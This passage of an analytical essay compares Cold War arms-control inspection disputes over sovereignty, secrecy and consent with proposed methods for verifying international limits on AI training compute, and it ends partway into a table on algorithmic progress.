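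American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that having a trained dog sniff luggage at an airport was not a search, because the sniff revealed only whether the luggage contained illegal drugs. But in 2013 it ruled that police had carried out a search when they brought a dog to the front door of a house, because they had entered private property to do it. Neither case concerned arms control, but they suggest that the imaginary inspector would still need legal authority to enter a factory, even if he learned nothing private there.

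Satellites are the opposite of the imaginary inspector, since they reveal a great deal without entering anyone's territory. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's countries. The Soviet Union dismissed this as espionage, and in 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of Krass's 1985 book, recounts that Moscow at first objected to satellites on the same grounds and claimed the space above its territory as its airspace. The Americans compared space to the high seas, which are open to everyone. In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its objection without explanation.

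Satellite pictures were in many ways as good as those from aircraft, and American planners used them to choose targets. A government worried only about secrets would have had little reason to tolerate satellites while still rejecting aircraft. Krass thinks Soviet leaders most likely tolerated satellites because they realised how useful their own would be. He also thinks American silence helped. From 1961 until 1978, US officials did not publicly admit that they were photographing the Soviet Union from space. Soviet leaders knew about the satellites, but the silence spared them a public humiliation. If Krass is right that this mattered, they cared about status as well as secrecy.

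The Soviet Union accepted inspection in Antarctica, which held few military secrets and was not Soviet territory. We can't tell which of these two facts made inspection acceptable, and this weakens the case as evidence about Soviet motives.

### The Baruch Plan

The territorial complaint had its first big test in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

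Baruch had taken most of this from an earlier American report. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, that report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing a convention that would ban atomic weapons without creating the authority Baruch wanted, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. According to a July press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Gromyko called sovereignty one of the cornerstones of the United Nations and said that an autonomous control agency was irreconcilable with the UN Charter. He wanted the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto,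 to make all final decisions. On 30 December the commission adopted the plan's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

The imaginary inspector would not have satisfied Gromyko, because a foreign body would still have owned Soviet uranium mines and other states could still have punished the Soviet Union despite its veto. In June 1947 Moscow proposed an international commission with limited inspection rights, subject to the veto, according to an American chronology that the advocacy group ICAAD has put online. On paper, the Soviet Union could accept some foreign inspectors on its soil, but not a body it couldn't overrule.

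The Soviet Union also had a strong practical reason to reject the plan, and would probably have done so even if it had not cared about sovereignty. It was building its own bomb, which it first tested in August 1949, and the plan would have stopped that work while the United States still had its weapons. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily consider an agreement possible or desirable.

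According to the ICAAD chronology, a UN committee reported in October 1949 that the majority, unlike the Soviet Union, put world security above sovereignty. But most of the states that had voted for the plan in 1946 had no atomic industry to hand over, so the majority was less generous than this suggests.

### Gorbachev's change of policy

For the next four decades, Soviet negotiators insisted that verification must not prejudice states' sovereign rights or go further than a treaty's specific obligations required. Krass writes in the SIPRI chapter that these rights certainly included the right to keep sensitive military information from potential enemies. The sovereignty objection therefore covered the fear of espionage, and a Soviet diplomat could defend military secrets while talking only about sovereignty.

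In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev approved an agreement in Stockholm that introduced on-site inspection into the European security system (Krass 1996, *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*). States could inspect each other's military exercises, and a host could not refuse an inspection unless it had already accepted three that year. The INF Treaty, which provided for resident inspectors, followed in 1987.

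Soviet territory and international law were the same in 1987 as in 1983, but the new leaders expected inspection to do less harm and bring more benefit than their predecessors had expected. Even the general who had argued in the Politburo against inspectors was worried about embarrassing secrets. By then, at least, appeals to sovereignty seem to have been mainly a respectable way to defend secrecy.

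This doesn't prove that earlier Soviet leaders were insincere. A landowner who sells his neighbour a right of way may have sincerely objected to trespassers before the sale. Gorbachev may have valued sovereignty as much as Gromyko did but thought he was getting enough in return for giving up part of it.

States can also come to accept inspections more easily as they get used to them. Anderson and McDonald (2017), in *Deter and Downsize*, argue that decades of inspections helped the United States and Russia accept more intrusive ones under New START. Cold War agreements assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads. New START inspectors could check how many a particular missile actually carried, which both sides would probably have rejected during the Cold War.

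### "Anytime, anywhere"

The United States changed its position in the opposite direction. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush took a draft chemical weapons treaty to Geneva that would have given states no right to refuse short-notice inspections of many sites. The United States had made the same "anytime, anywhere" demand in the first INF talks. The Soviet Union reasonably objected that the draft was unequal, because it covered sites a government owned or controlled, which meant every Soviet factory but not private American ones.

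The Soviet Union then became willing to accept intrusive inspections. According to Chayes, in 1986 Gorbachev went further towards challenge inspections than the United States was prepared to accept. In August 1987 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Geneva negotiators that the Soviet Union would accept challenge inspections with no right of refusal. In the INF talks, the United States dropped its demand for unlimited inspection, and by 1991 it wanted the chemical weapons treaty to give host states more control over what inspectors could see.

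Some had suspected long before that the United States never meant its offers. A 1949 paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the charge that Washington insisted on inspection until the Soviet Union submitted a plan that provided for it, and then decided that inspection was less important. That charge was weaker than the later one, because the Soviet plan of 1947 let Moscow veto the commission's decisions.

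A simple calculation shows when a government might propose inspections that it doesn't want. Let q be the chance that the other side refuses, R the propaganda value of a refusal, and C the cost of having to go through with the inspections. The proposal pays if

qR > (1 − q)C

or

q > C/(C + R)

If C is 4 and R is 1, the proposal is worth making as long as the chance of refusal, q, is above 80 per cent. After decades of Soviet refusals, an American official in 1984 could reasonably have thought it was that high. Gorbachev made refusal less likely, and the same proposal was no longer worth making.

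A more innocent explanation is that the agencies and companies that would have had to admit Soviet inspectors may not have seen the proposal's drawbacks until Soviet acceptance became likely. They had little reason to study it while nobody expected Moscow to accept it. Krass reports that even Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had trouble getting estimates of how much sensitive information the United States gained and lost through inspections.

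Both explanations are probably partly true. The CIA had warned about the risks to American secrets since 1951, so part of the government knew that unlimited inspection would have serious drawbacks, whatever the politicians who proposed it believed. Either way, a government's public position is poor evidence of what it would sign. Soviet refusals before 1986 were no guide to what the Soviet Union would accept a year later, and the United States demanded far more inspection than it would accept itself.

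### Private factories and the US Constitution

The conflict with domestic law was sharpest under the CWC, because it brought inspectors into private industry. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has applied it to the private parts of business premises as well as to homes. Under the treaty, a challenge inspection can take place even at a company that has never made a regulated chemical.

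Routine inspections are the easier case because a judge can issue an administrative warrant even if nobody suspects the owner of wrongdoing, as long as the authorities chose the plant under a neutral plan. Random selection, which the American negotiator mocked in the biological weapons protocol, therefore helps in an American court.

A challenge inspection starts with an accusation, and making chemical weapons is a crime. The Senate therefore required the government to get a criminal search warrant if the owner of the site refused consent. To issue one, a judge must find "probable cause", meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In the earlier example of a trigger applied to 1,000 sites, only about 8 per cent of flagged sites were guilty, so a judge would probably reject a request based on that flag alone. A foreign government with better evidence may be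 unwilling to give it to an American court because it wants to protect its spies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that escorts inspectors, describes the procedure in its bulletin *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004). The bureau notifies the company and asks for its consent. If the company refuses, the bureau helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, whose terms may change how the inspection proceeds. The treaty's deadline for access to an undeclared site leaves time to go to court but not for a long legal fight.

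The treaty's drafters foresaw this problem. The CWC's inspection annex requires the host to allow the greatest degree of access "taking into account any constitutional obligations it may ..." about property rights or searches. An American judge can therefore refuse a warrant without necessarily putting the United States in breach of the treaty. But access then varies with each country's constitution, and a government that controls its courts could use the clause to keep inspectors out.

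Some American lawyers also objected that international inspectors would exercise federal power without being appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers. The imaginary inspector would not satisfy them, because this objection applies regardless of what he might learn.

The companies with the most at stake were less worried. According to Chayes, the main association of American chemical manufacturers strongly supported the treaty and gave technical advice. Because a company can consent to a search, the conflict was largely theoretical for the association's members. It was more serious for businesses that had no part in the negotiations but could still face a challenge inspection.

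### The Senate's conditions

The Senate approved the CWC in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of its foreign relations committee, had insisted on conditions, and the final resolution contained 28. The treaty did not permit reservations, which are exceptions a state makes for itself when it joins, but Chayes considers the conditions to be reservations in effect. She singles out three: a right to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, a ban on taking samples out of the country, and a narrower definition of the industries that must make declarations.

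The law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the CWC lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The CWC itself gives no state such a right.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't require this power, because it protects private owners from the government. The President's refusal protects the government itself, and it covers military bases, which have no private owner. The ban on exporting samples is also more about protecting secrets than limiting searches, since a sample may reveal how a company makes its products. If the imaginary inspector existed, the warrant requirement would still make sense, but the other two rules would have little purpose. Helms's conditions therefore responded both to a real constitutional problem and to a fear of espionage that managed access already addressed.

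No President has had to decide whether to refuse a challenge inspection, because nobody has requested one of the United States. The power could still do harm by making refusal look normal. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is violating the treaty, and that 90 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of honest states would refuse an inspection. After a refusal, the chance that the state is a violator is

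0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 50 per cent

If honest states start to follow the American example and 30 per cent of them refuse, the chance is only

0.09/(0.09 + 0.27) = 25 per cent

The more often honest states claim a right to refuse, the better violators can hide among them.

In the treaty's early years, the United States submitted reports late and argued with inspectors over the tagging and weighing of munitions, and Chayes finds that Russia and South Korea copied this behaviour. Much of her evidence comes from an unpublished student thesis. Both countries also had chemical weapons to declare, so they may have been uncooperative even without the American example. The ban on exporting samples has had a clearer effect. It keeps the OPCW from sending American samples to laboratories abroad, which Chayes calls a major problem in practice.

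### Unequal duties under the NPT

The NPT allows members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to keep their weapons, although they must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspectors. Chayes notes that India, Brazil and Argentina gave this inequality as their reason for not joining.

One way to check such a claim is to see whether the same government accepts inspectors on equal terms. In 1991, before either had joined the NPT, Argentina and Brazil set up their joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. India joined the CWC as an original member, declared a stockpile of chemical weapons and destroyed it under international inspection. So none of the three governments objected to all foreign inspectors.

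India's case is less clear than this suggests, because India wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998. An equal treaty would have required India to disarm along with everyone else, and its willingness to destroy its chemical weapons doesn't show that it would have given up nuclear ones. It is easier to believe that the inequality itself was the obstacle for Argentina and Brazil, which both eventually joined.

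The NPT is unequal both in who may have nuclear weapons and in who must admit inspectors. Inspections can be made more equal fairly easily. In 1967 the United States offered to open its civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, partly because West Germany and others feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. Inspecting American plants makes the treaty fairer, but it takes up inspectors' time and can't uncover illegal bombs, because the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. It also doesn't change the deeper inequality in who may have them.

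Other states put up with that inequality partly because they feared American and Soviet weapons and hoped for the promised reductions. Chayes thinks they have become less tolerant since the end of the Cold War, particularly now that several states outside the treaty have nuclear weapons. Better inspection rules can't remove this grievance because it is about which states have nuclear weapons.

### Consent

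Defenders of inspection often reply that a state uses its sovereignty when it joins a treaty. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty*, quotes a version of this argument from a 1970 book by Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who later headed the IAEA. Blix called a voluntary treaty obligation an expression of a state's sovereignty rather than a limit on it. But in the same book he compared sovereignty to a bundle of powers and admitted that limits on any of them "nibble at the sovereignty".

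The political scientists Michael Ross Fowler and Julie Marie Bunck, whose work Perez reviews, treat these as rival theories. In the "chunk" theory, a state has sovereignty entirely or not at all, so signing a treaty leaves it intact. In the "basket" theory, sovereignty is a collection of rights, and a state can give some away and keep the rest. Perez thinks they exaggerate the difference. A person who signs an employment contract exercises freedom and has less of it afterward. Similarly, a state's consent can show that a treaty doesn't wrong it, even though the state has given up some sovereignty.

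A state's consent best answers the objection that inspections violate its territory, because the state has invited the inspectors in. It is a weaker answer to a factory owner, who never signed the treaty. In 1957 the US Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement take away American civilians' constitutional right to a jury trial, so the US government can't simply sign away its citizens' constitutional rights.

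Consent also means less when a state has few alternatives. Iraq accepted UN inspectors after losing a war, and Syria joined the CWC under threat of American air strikes. International law treats a treaty as void if a state concluded it because of an unlawful threat of force. Economic pressure generally doesn't void a treaty, so a poor country that joins one to keep its trade has legally consented, even if it had little choice.

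A state can also sign a treaty it doesn't fully understand. SIPRI reports that in 1977 several equatorial countries refused to treat the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as final. They said developing countries had lacked adequate scientific advice when governments drafted it.

Perez also asks who gives consent. He criticises writers on sovereignty for focusing on governments and experts and neglecting the governed. North Korea's rulers could accept or reject inspectors without asking anyone, so we can't infer from their decision what North Koreans wanted. The same is true of a dictator who rejects inspectors in the name of national sovereignty.

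### The right to withdraw

Consent is more convincing if a state can withdraw it. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. But this also lets a violator leave when inspectors are close to finding the violation.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring the required inspection agreement into force until 1992. The IAEA then asked to inspect two sites where it suspected undeclared nuclear work. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. Under international pressure, it suspended its withdrawal hours before the withdrawal would have taken effect, as Perez recounts.

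In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its existing reactors and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for two new reactors, less suited to making bombs, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. The United States let North Korea postpone the disputed inspections until a later stage because Secretary of State Warren Christopher thought stopping plutonium production was more urgent. North Korea had therefore used its right to leave to obtain a delay in inspections and a promise of new reactors. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

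Chayes says that the ease of withdrawal lowers the NPT's value. But forbidding withdrawal would be hard to reconcile with the argument from consent, since no government can foresee what its country will need in fifty years. A compromise would let a state leave but continue inspections of whatever it acquired as a member. Perez argued in an earlier article for a right to keep inspecting after withdrawal. A departing government could ignore this right, but withdrawal would no longer give it a legal excuse for expelling the inspectors.

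### Reciprocity

A government may find a loss of authority easier to accept if its rival gives up the same amount. The INF Treaty was strictly reciprocal, even where this was of little use for verification, as at the American plant in Utah. Each side gave up some control over its territory and gained an equal right to inspect on the other's. This removes the objection that the terms are unequal and makes the loss of control seem more like part of a bargain.

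Equal rules can still have unequal effects. A country with a large chemical industry gets more inspections than one with hardly any. Most CWC members gain the OPCW's findings, not access to their rivals' factories. Reciprocity also does little for a factory owner, whose rights are no better protected when owners in other countries have to admit inspectors too.

Reciprocity can also give a state a reason to stop cooperating. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from the sites covered by New START, arguing that Western flight bans and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from visiting the United States. Washington disputed this. Russia had other motives during its war in Ukraine, but because inspection rights were reciprocal, it could present its refusal as a demand for equal treatment.

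### Sovereignty as good standing

Antonia Chayes and Abram Chayes, a former State Department legal adviser, went further in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states now depend on one another so much that independence in the old sense has little value. In a phrase that Perez quotes, sovereignty has become "membership in reasonably good standing" in international treaties and organisations. On this view, admitting inspectors helps a state keep its sovereignty, because a state that shuts them out loses influence, trade and trust.

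The Chayeses reached this view by studying why states break treaties. They found that most violations come from a lack of capacity, unclear rules or other priorities, and few from deliberate defiance. They therefore thought punishment was usually a serious mistake. In their view, a treaty organisation should review each member's record, ask for explanations and help it to comply. They expected the wish to avoid shame to bring about much of the remaining compliance. Verification would then be part of a discussion with the member, much more than a search for wrongdoing.

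This theory describes many treaties well. For example, a Mine Ban member that is late in clearing its minefields usually needs more money and time. But the theory doesn't fit the Soviet biological weapons programme well, because the Soviet Union kept its good standing by lying for almost two decades. Concern for good standing restrains a secret violator only if someone can expose the violation, so the theory depends on inspectors or defectors as much as Iklé's does.

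The Chayeses want treaty organisations to work with national experts and shield them from their own foreign ministries, and Perez asks who elected these experts. He also doubts that discussion can settle a conflict of basic values. Some members of the whaling convention supported a ban on commercial whaling so that whales could recover and hunting could resume, while others thought that hunting whales was wrong in itself. A member on the losing side of such an argument may prefer to leave, as Japan did in 2019.

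North Korea was a test for both schools. The Chayeses wrote that even this "so-called hermit state" could not entirely resist the pressure, while Fowler and Bunck saw the dispute as a contest of power between sovereign states. Perez wrote in 1996 that both were right, since the United States had combined legal demands with patient efforts to draw North Korea into cooperation. North Korea's later withdrawal and nuclear test suggest that its leaders valued a bomb more than good standing.

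How much a state suffers from losing its good standing also depends on its power. The United States attached 28 conditions to the CWC and remained an influential member, but a small country that depends on foreign trade could hardly have done the same. The Chayeses' account explains why weak states accept inspectors they would rather refuse, but it doesn't show that those states are wrong to resent having to.

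## How limits on AI training compute would be verified

A treaty that limits AI needs something inspectors can count, as they once counted missiles and launchers. Many researchers propose training compute, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and big buildings. Algorithms and data are harder to track because a developer can carry them out of the building on a disk. Electricity is harder too, because it has so many uses that accounting for it would mean monitoring much of the economy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the American research organisation RAND, argues that accounting for chips would therefore be less intrusive.

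Chip production is also concentrated. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. These factories depend on a few kinds of specialised machine, so Scher and Thiergart think states could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

### Thresholds and the need to add up

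A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies. The rule may oblige a developer to declare a training run, to test the resulting model or not to train it at all. To estimate the operations in a run, multiply four numbers:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

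100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would prohibit a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if a company divided that run equally among ten sites with 10,000 chips each, each site would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, and together they would produce the same model. The limit therefore has to apply to all the computation used to train a model, wherever it takes place and whoever owns the chips. This has to include earlier training, or a developer could stop just below the limit, save the model and continue next month under a new name. Researchers call splitting up training to avoid a limit "structured training", and it resembles the way bank customers split a large cash deposit to avoid a report.

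An adding-up rule only works if the verifier knows which sites belong together, and a violator will hide this. Splitting a training run across sites is also practical. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect that states could do the same with many smaller ones. Their example is 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and they note that a state determined to cheat could afford to pay 30 per cent more for this. Inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, each a twentieth the size of a single large one.

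### What a verifier has to establish

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists as many as a hundred separate measures. Baker and colleagues offer a simpler way to organise them. A verifier can be confident that nobody has broken the rules if four things are true:

- The developer really used its chips as it declared.
- The declared uses comply with the rules.
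- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared data centre, or a scattered collection of chips that could do the same job.

They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They mostly leave out smaller projects, because checking them would require much more precise methods and might extend to consumers' own computers.

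Scher and Thiergart organise their study around three goals: to locate AI chips, to verify that known chips are not doing a large training run, and to confirm that evaluators are testing the model the developer trained or deployed. They chose these goals to illustrate the range of methods and do not claim that a treaty should adopt them. They assume that a government would be willing to spend billions of dollars to evade detection.

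### Finding the chips

A government can use satellites to look for data centres without anyone's permission. The images show construction and power lines, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that analysts could tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Analysts might even struggle to tell a data centre from another industrial building, though its cooling equipment may help identify it. A state could also build a data centre underground or underwater, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

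Spies, hackers and intercepted messages can reveal what happens inside a building. They can also reveal other secrets, and the host can't use managed access to limit what is exposed. Other countries may have no way to check what one government's spies report.

Chip inventories reveal less. Each owner would register its chips and their locations, and update the register after every sale. Verifiers would check a random sample of chips at each stage, from manufacture to destruction. The register would show how much computing power a country has and where it is, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

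The main gap in verification is the chips already in use. New chips are easier to track because they all come from a few factories. An estimated 2 million or more of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of its time, were shipped in 2023 and 2024 combined. If a register missed 2 per cent of 2 million chips, the missing 40,000 could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days at the speed and utilisation of the earlier example.

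Commercial records can help fill this gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests comparing a buyer's declared use of its chips with its line of business, and auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. It classes the comparison as not invasive and the audits as relatively invasive. The audits cannot cover chips that a developer keeps on its own premises because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, the developer does not use those chips through a cloud company.

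Verifiers could also locate a chip by measuring how quickly it responds to a signal. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals from several servers narrow the area. A delay could make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The test reveals little except a rough location. But each chip would have to sign its responses with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could use it to respond from somewhere else.

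Inspectors in data centres could count the chips, check the identity of a random sample and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could also monitor the exits, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk. They would see how the owner arranges its equipment, and perhaps other work in the same building, so Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI chips away from military sites. Counting chips doesn't reveal what they compute. Inspectors could learn a great deal about that by reading the code, but they would also see secrets that a competitor would pay billions for.

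### Checking what the chips did

A less intrusive way to check the work is to recompute parts of it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. A developer can save copies of the weights along the way, and a verifier can use these copies as follows:

1. The developer keeps a record of the run that includes the code, the data, the settings and the saved weights.
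2. It sends the record to a small "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have secured.
3. The verifier picks segments of the run at random. For each one, the cluster starts from the saved weights, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved copy.
4. The cluster reports only whether the results match, so the verifier never sees the weights or the data.
5. The verifier adds up the confirmed work and subtracts it from what the developer's chips could have done in that time. If too little is left for an illegal run, the developer passes.

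A violator might invent work to cover the time its chips spent on an illegal run. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier recomputes m of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If 5 per cent of segments are false and the verifier recomputes 50, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 92 per cent. If only 1 per cent are false, the chance is about 40 per cent. This assumes that recomputing a false segment always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to forge records that pass, and they don't know which extra tests would rule this out.

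The subtraction in the last step also leaves room for cheating. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that in theory needs 10²⁵ FLOP may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could falsely claim such repetition and use the time for something else. Measurement errors also leave room for cheating. If a verifier can account for the work of a million chips only to within 5 per cent, the uncertain part equals the work of 50,000 chips. In the earlier example, that would come to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which could hide a whole illegal run.

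In principle, recomputing reveals only whether the developer told the truth. But the developer has to hand over its most valuable secrets to the trusted cluster, which must not leak them. Both sides would need to be sure that nobody in the supply chain had hidden a weakness in the cluster's chips.

Sensors need no such records. Training and everyday use of a model tend to draw power in different patterns, so inspectors might be able to tell them apart using a meter that reveals little else. A violator could disguise the pattern, though, perhaps by making its training 20 per cent slower. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors briefly read the code while sensors record the pattern of approved work, then return only if the pattern changes. Researchers have identified computing jobs from such patterns, but it is unclear whether this would work against a government trying to fool the sensors.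 Baker and colleagues think these high-level measurements are too coarse to do more than support other methods.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections inside it and slow connections to anything outside it. Training across many groups requires them to share gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, while a model that answers questions only has to send out text. At two bytes per gradient value, a model with 100 billion weights produces 200 gigabytes of gradients at each training step, whereas a model that writes 100,000 word fragments a second sends out less than a megabyte in that second. Inspectors could enforce the limit with ordinary network equipment and cameras, without seeing any code.

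This would also slow permitted work with images and video, which needs more data. Researchers have found ways to train with less frequent exchanges, and if they keep improving these methods, the limit will stop fewer illegal runs or have to become stricter.

A third kind of device, a network tap, would copy data as it passed between chips or servers, revealing much of what they were doing. One tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to process the data immediately or keep only samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The method would provide raw evidence for checking declared work, but it does not cover undeclared clusters.

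### Chips that report on themselves

AI chips could also record their own work. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log with the chip's secret key. A verifier would then know which code and data had produced a model without recomputing anything. Baker and colleagues say that this would give the clearest view of a chip's work, because with every other method the verifier has to infer that work from outside the chip. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let a verifier run tests on the data without seeing it.

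Some of this technology already exists. Programmers have released a limited version of the signed logs as open-source software. The UK's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chips with Confidential Computing. The partners wanted these tests to succeed, so the results show that the basic idea works but not that it would withstand a hostile government.

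Chip security has a discouraging record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Flaws in a chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so states might have to replace AI chips that turned out to be insecure. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

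A cheaper option is to put a small guard processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. The guard can be slower and simpler than the chip it monitors, which makes it easier to secure. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

If it worked as intended, either design could reveal very little besides whether a country is complying. But a guard that can block illegal work can also let outsiders switch off a country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

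### People who might talk

An insider could expose a violation, as a defector did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, and AI development involves many people who could do this. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. A treaty could protect and reward employees who report violations, or let officials interview staff about an agreed list of subjects.

If each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 287 people reports it is 76 per cent. With 50 people it is 22 per cent, so a violator would keep the group small and choose its members carefully. Intimidation would lower both figures. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know about a violation, and these methods will become weaker.

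Interviews could also expose business or state secrets, so Baker and colleagues want the questions to be narrow. They do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could easily abuse them.

### Six layers and their weakest point

From these methods, Baker and colleagues assemble six "layers":

1. security features in the AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors such as power meters, combined with recomputing
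4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Each layer could in principle check all four conditions without the other layers, with some help from methods such as tracking chips. Using several layers would protect against the failure of any one.

A violator needs to escape detection at only one point, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose the chance of catching a false record is 90 per cent, the chance of catching secret work at a declared site is 80 per cent, and the chance of finding a hidden data centre is 30 per cent. A sensible violator builds a hidden data centre and faces a 30 per cent risk. In the first example of the deterrence condition, that is exactly where cheating breaks even. Better recomputing would change nothing. A whistleblower programme with a 40 per cent chance of exposing hidden sites would raise the risk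 to

1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58 per cent

if it worked independently of the other methods. But the layers may not be as separate as their number suggests. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies all at once.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design each method and put it into use. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year.

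| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of chips and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data exchange between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring data-centre exits | High | Under 2 years |
| Recognising approved work from power and network use | High | Under 2 years |
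| Locating chips by response time | High | 2–4 years |
| Recomputing samples | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Guard processors | Medium | 2–5 years |

They have "low confidence" in most of these estimates, which assume governments are making an effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The time counts from the start of that effort, so the two years since publication do not test the estimates.

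Baker and colleagues rank the methods' readiness similarly. They think whistleblower programmes and other methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve problems such as forged records and insecure chips. Funding for this work has been small compared with the cost of the chips. They mention $4.1 million in grants for guard processors in 2024, and a further $2–10 million expected for related hardware after an announcement in 2025. Manufacturing would cost far more, since precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for each of millions of chips. One sensor for a whole rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

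Both teams prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings and doubt that current chips could resist attack by a capable government. But their agreement is not strong independent evidence, because Scher and Thiergart drew on the other team's work before it was published, and each team thanks members of the other for help.

They differ more over inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can make up for missing technology. If a trusted cluster isn't ready, inspectors can read the code, perhaps while living on site with limited contact with home. Baker and colleagues put more weight on protecting secrets, and treat cameras and inspections of suspected sites as supplements. If governments needed a treaty within a year and would admit inspectors, Scher and Thiergart's methods would be more useful. If governments refused to admit them, they would have to wait for the technology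 Baker and colleagues describe or rely mainly on spies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, published a plain-language *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study that updates it to 2026. The *Summary* still says that inspections could begin almost immediately. It adds that more companies now sell chips specialised for running finished models. These chips would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined state might still use them to train models. A treaty could rely on such chips only if manufacturers designed them to be useless for training.

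### Better algorithms and a shorter warning

Improvements in algorithms make a fixed threshold weaker every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. The table applies this rate to the earlier example of a 90-day run.

| Years later | Compute for the same ability (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days |
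|---|---|---|
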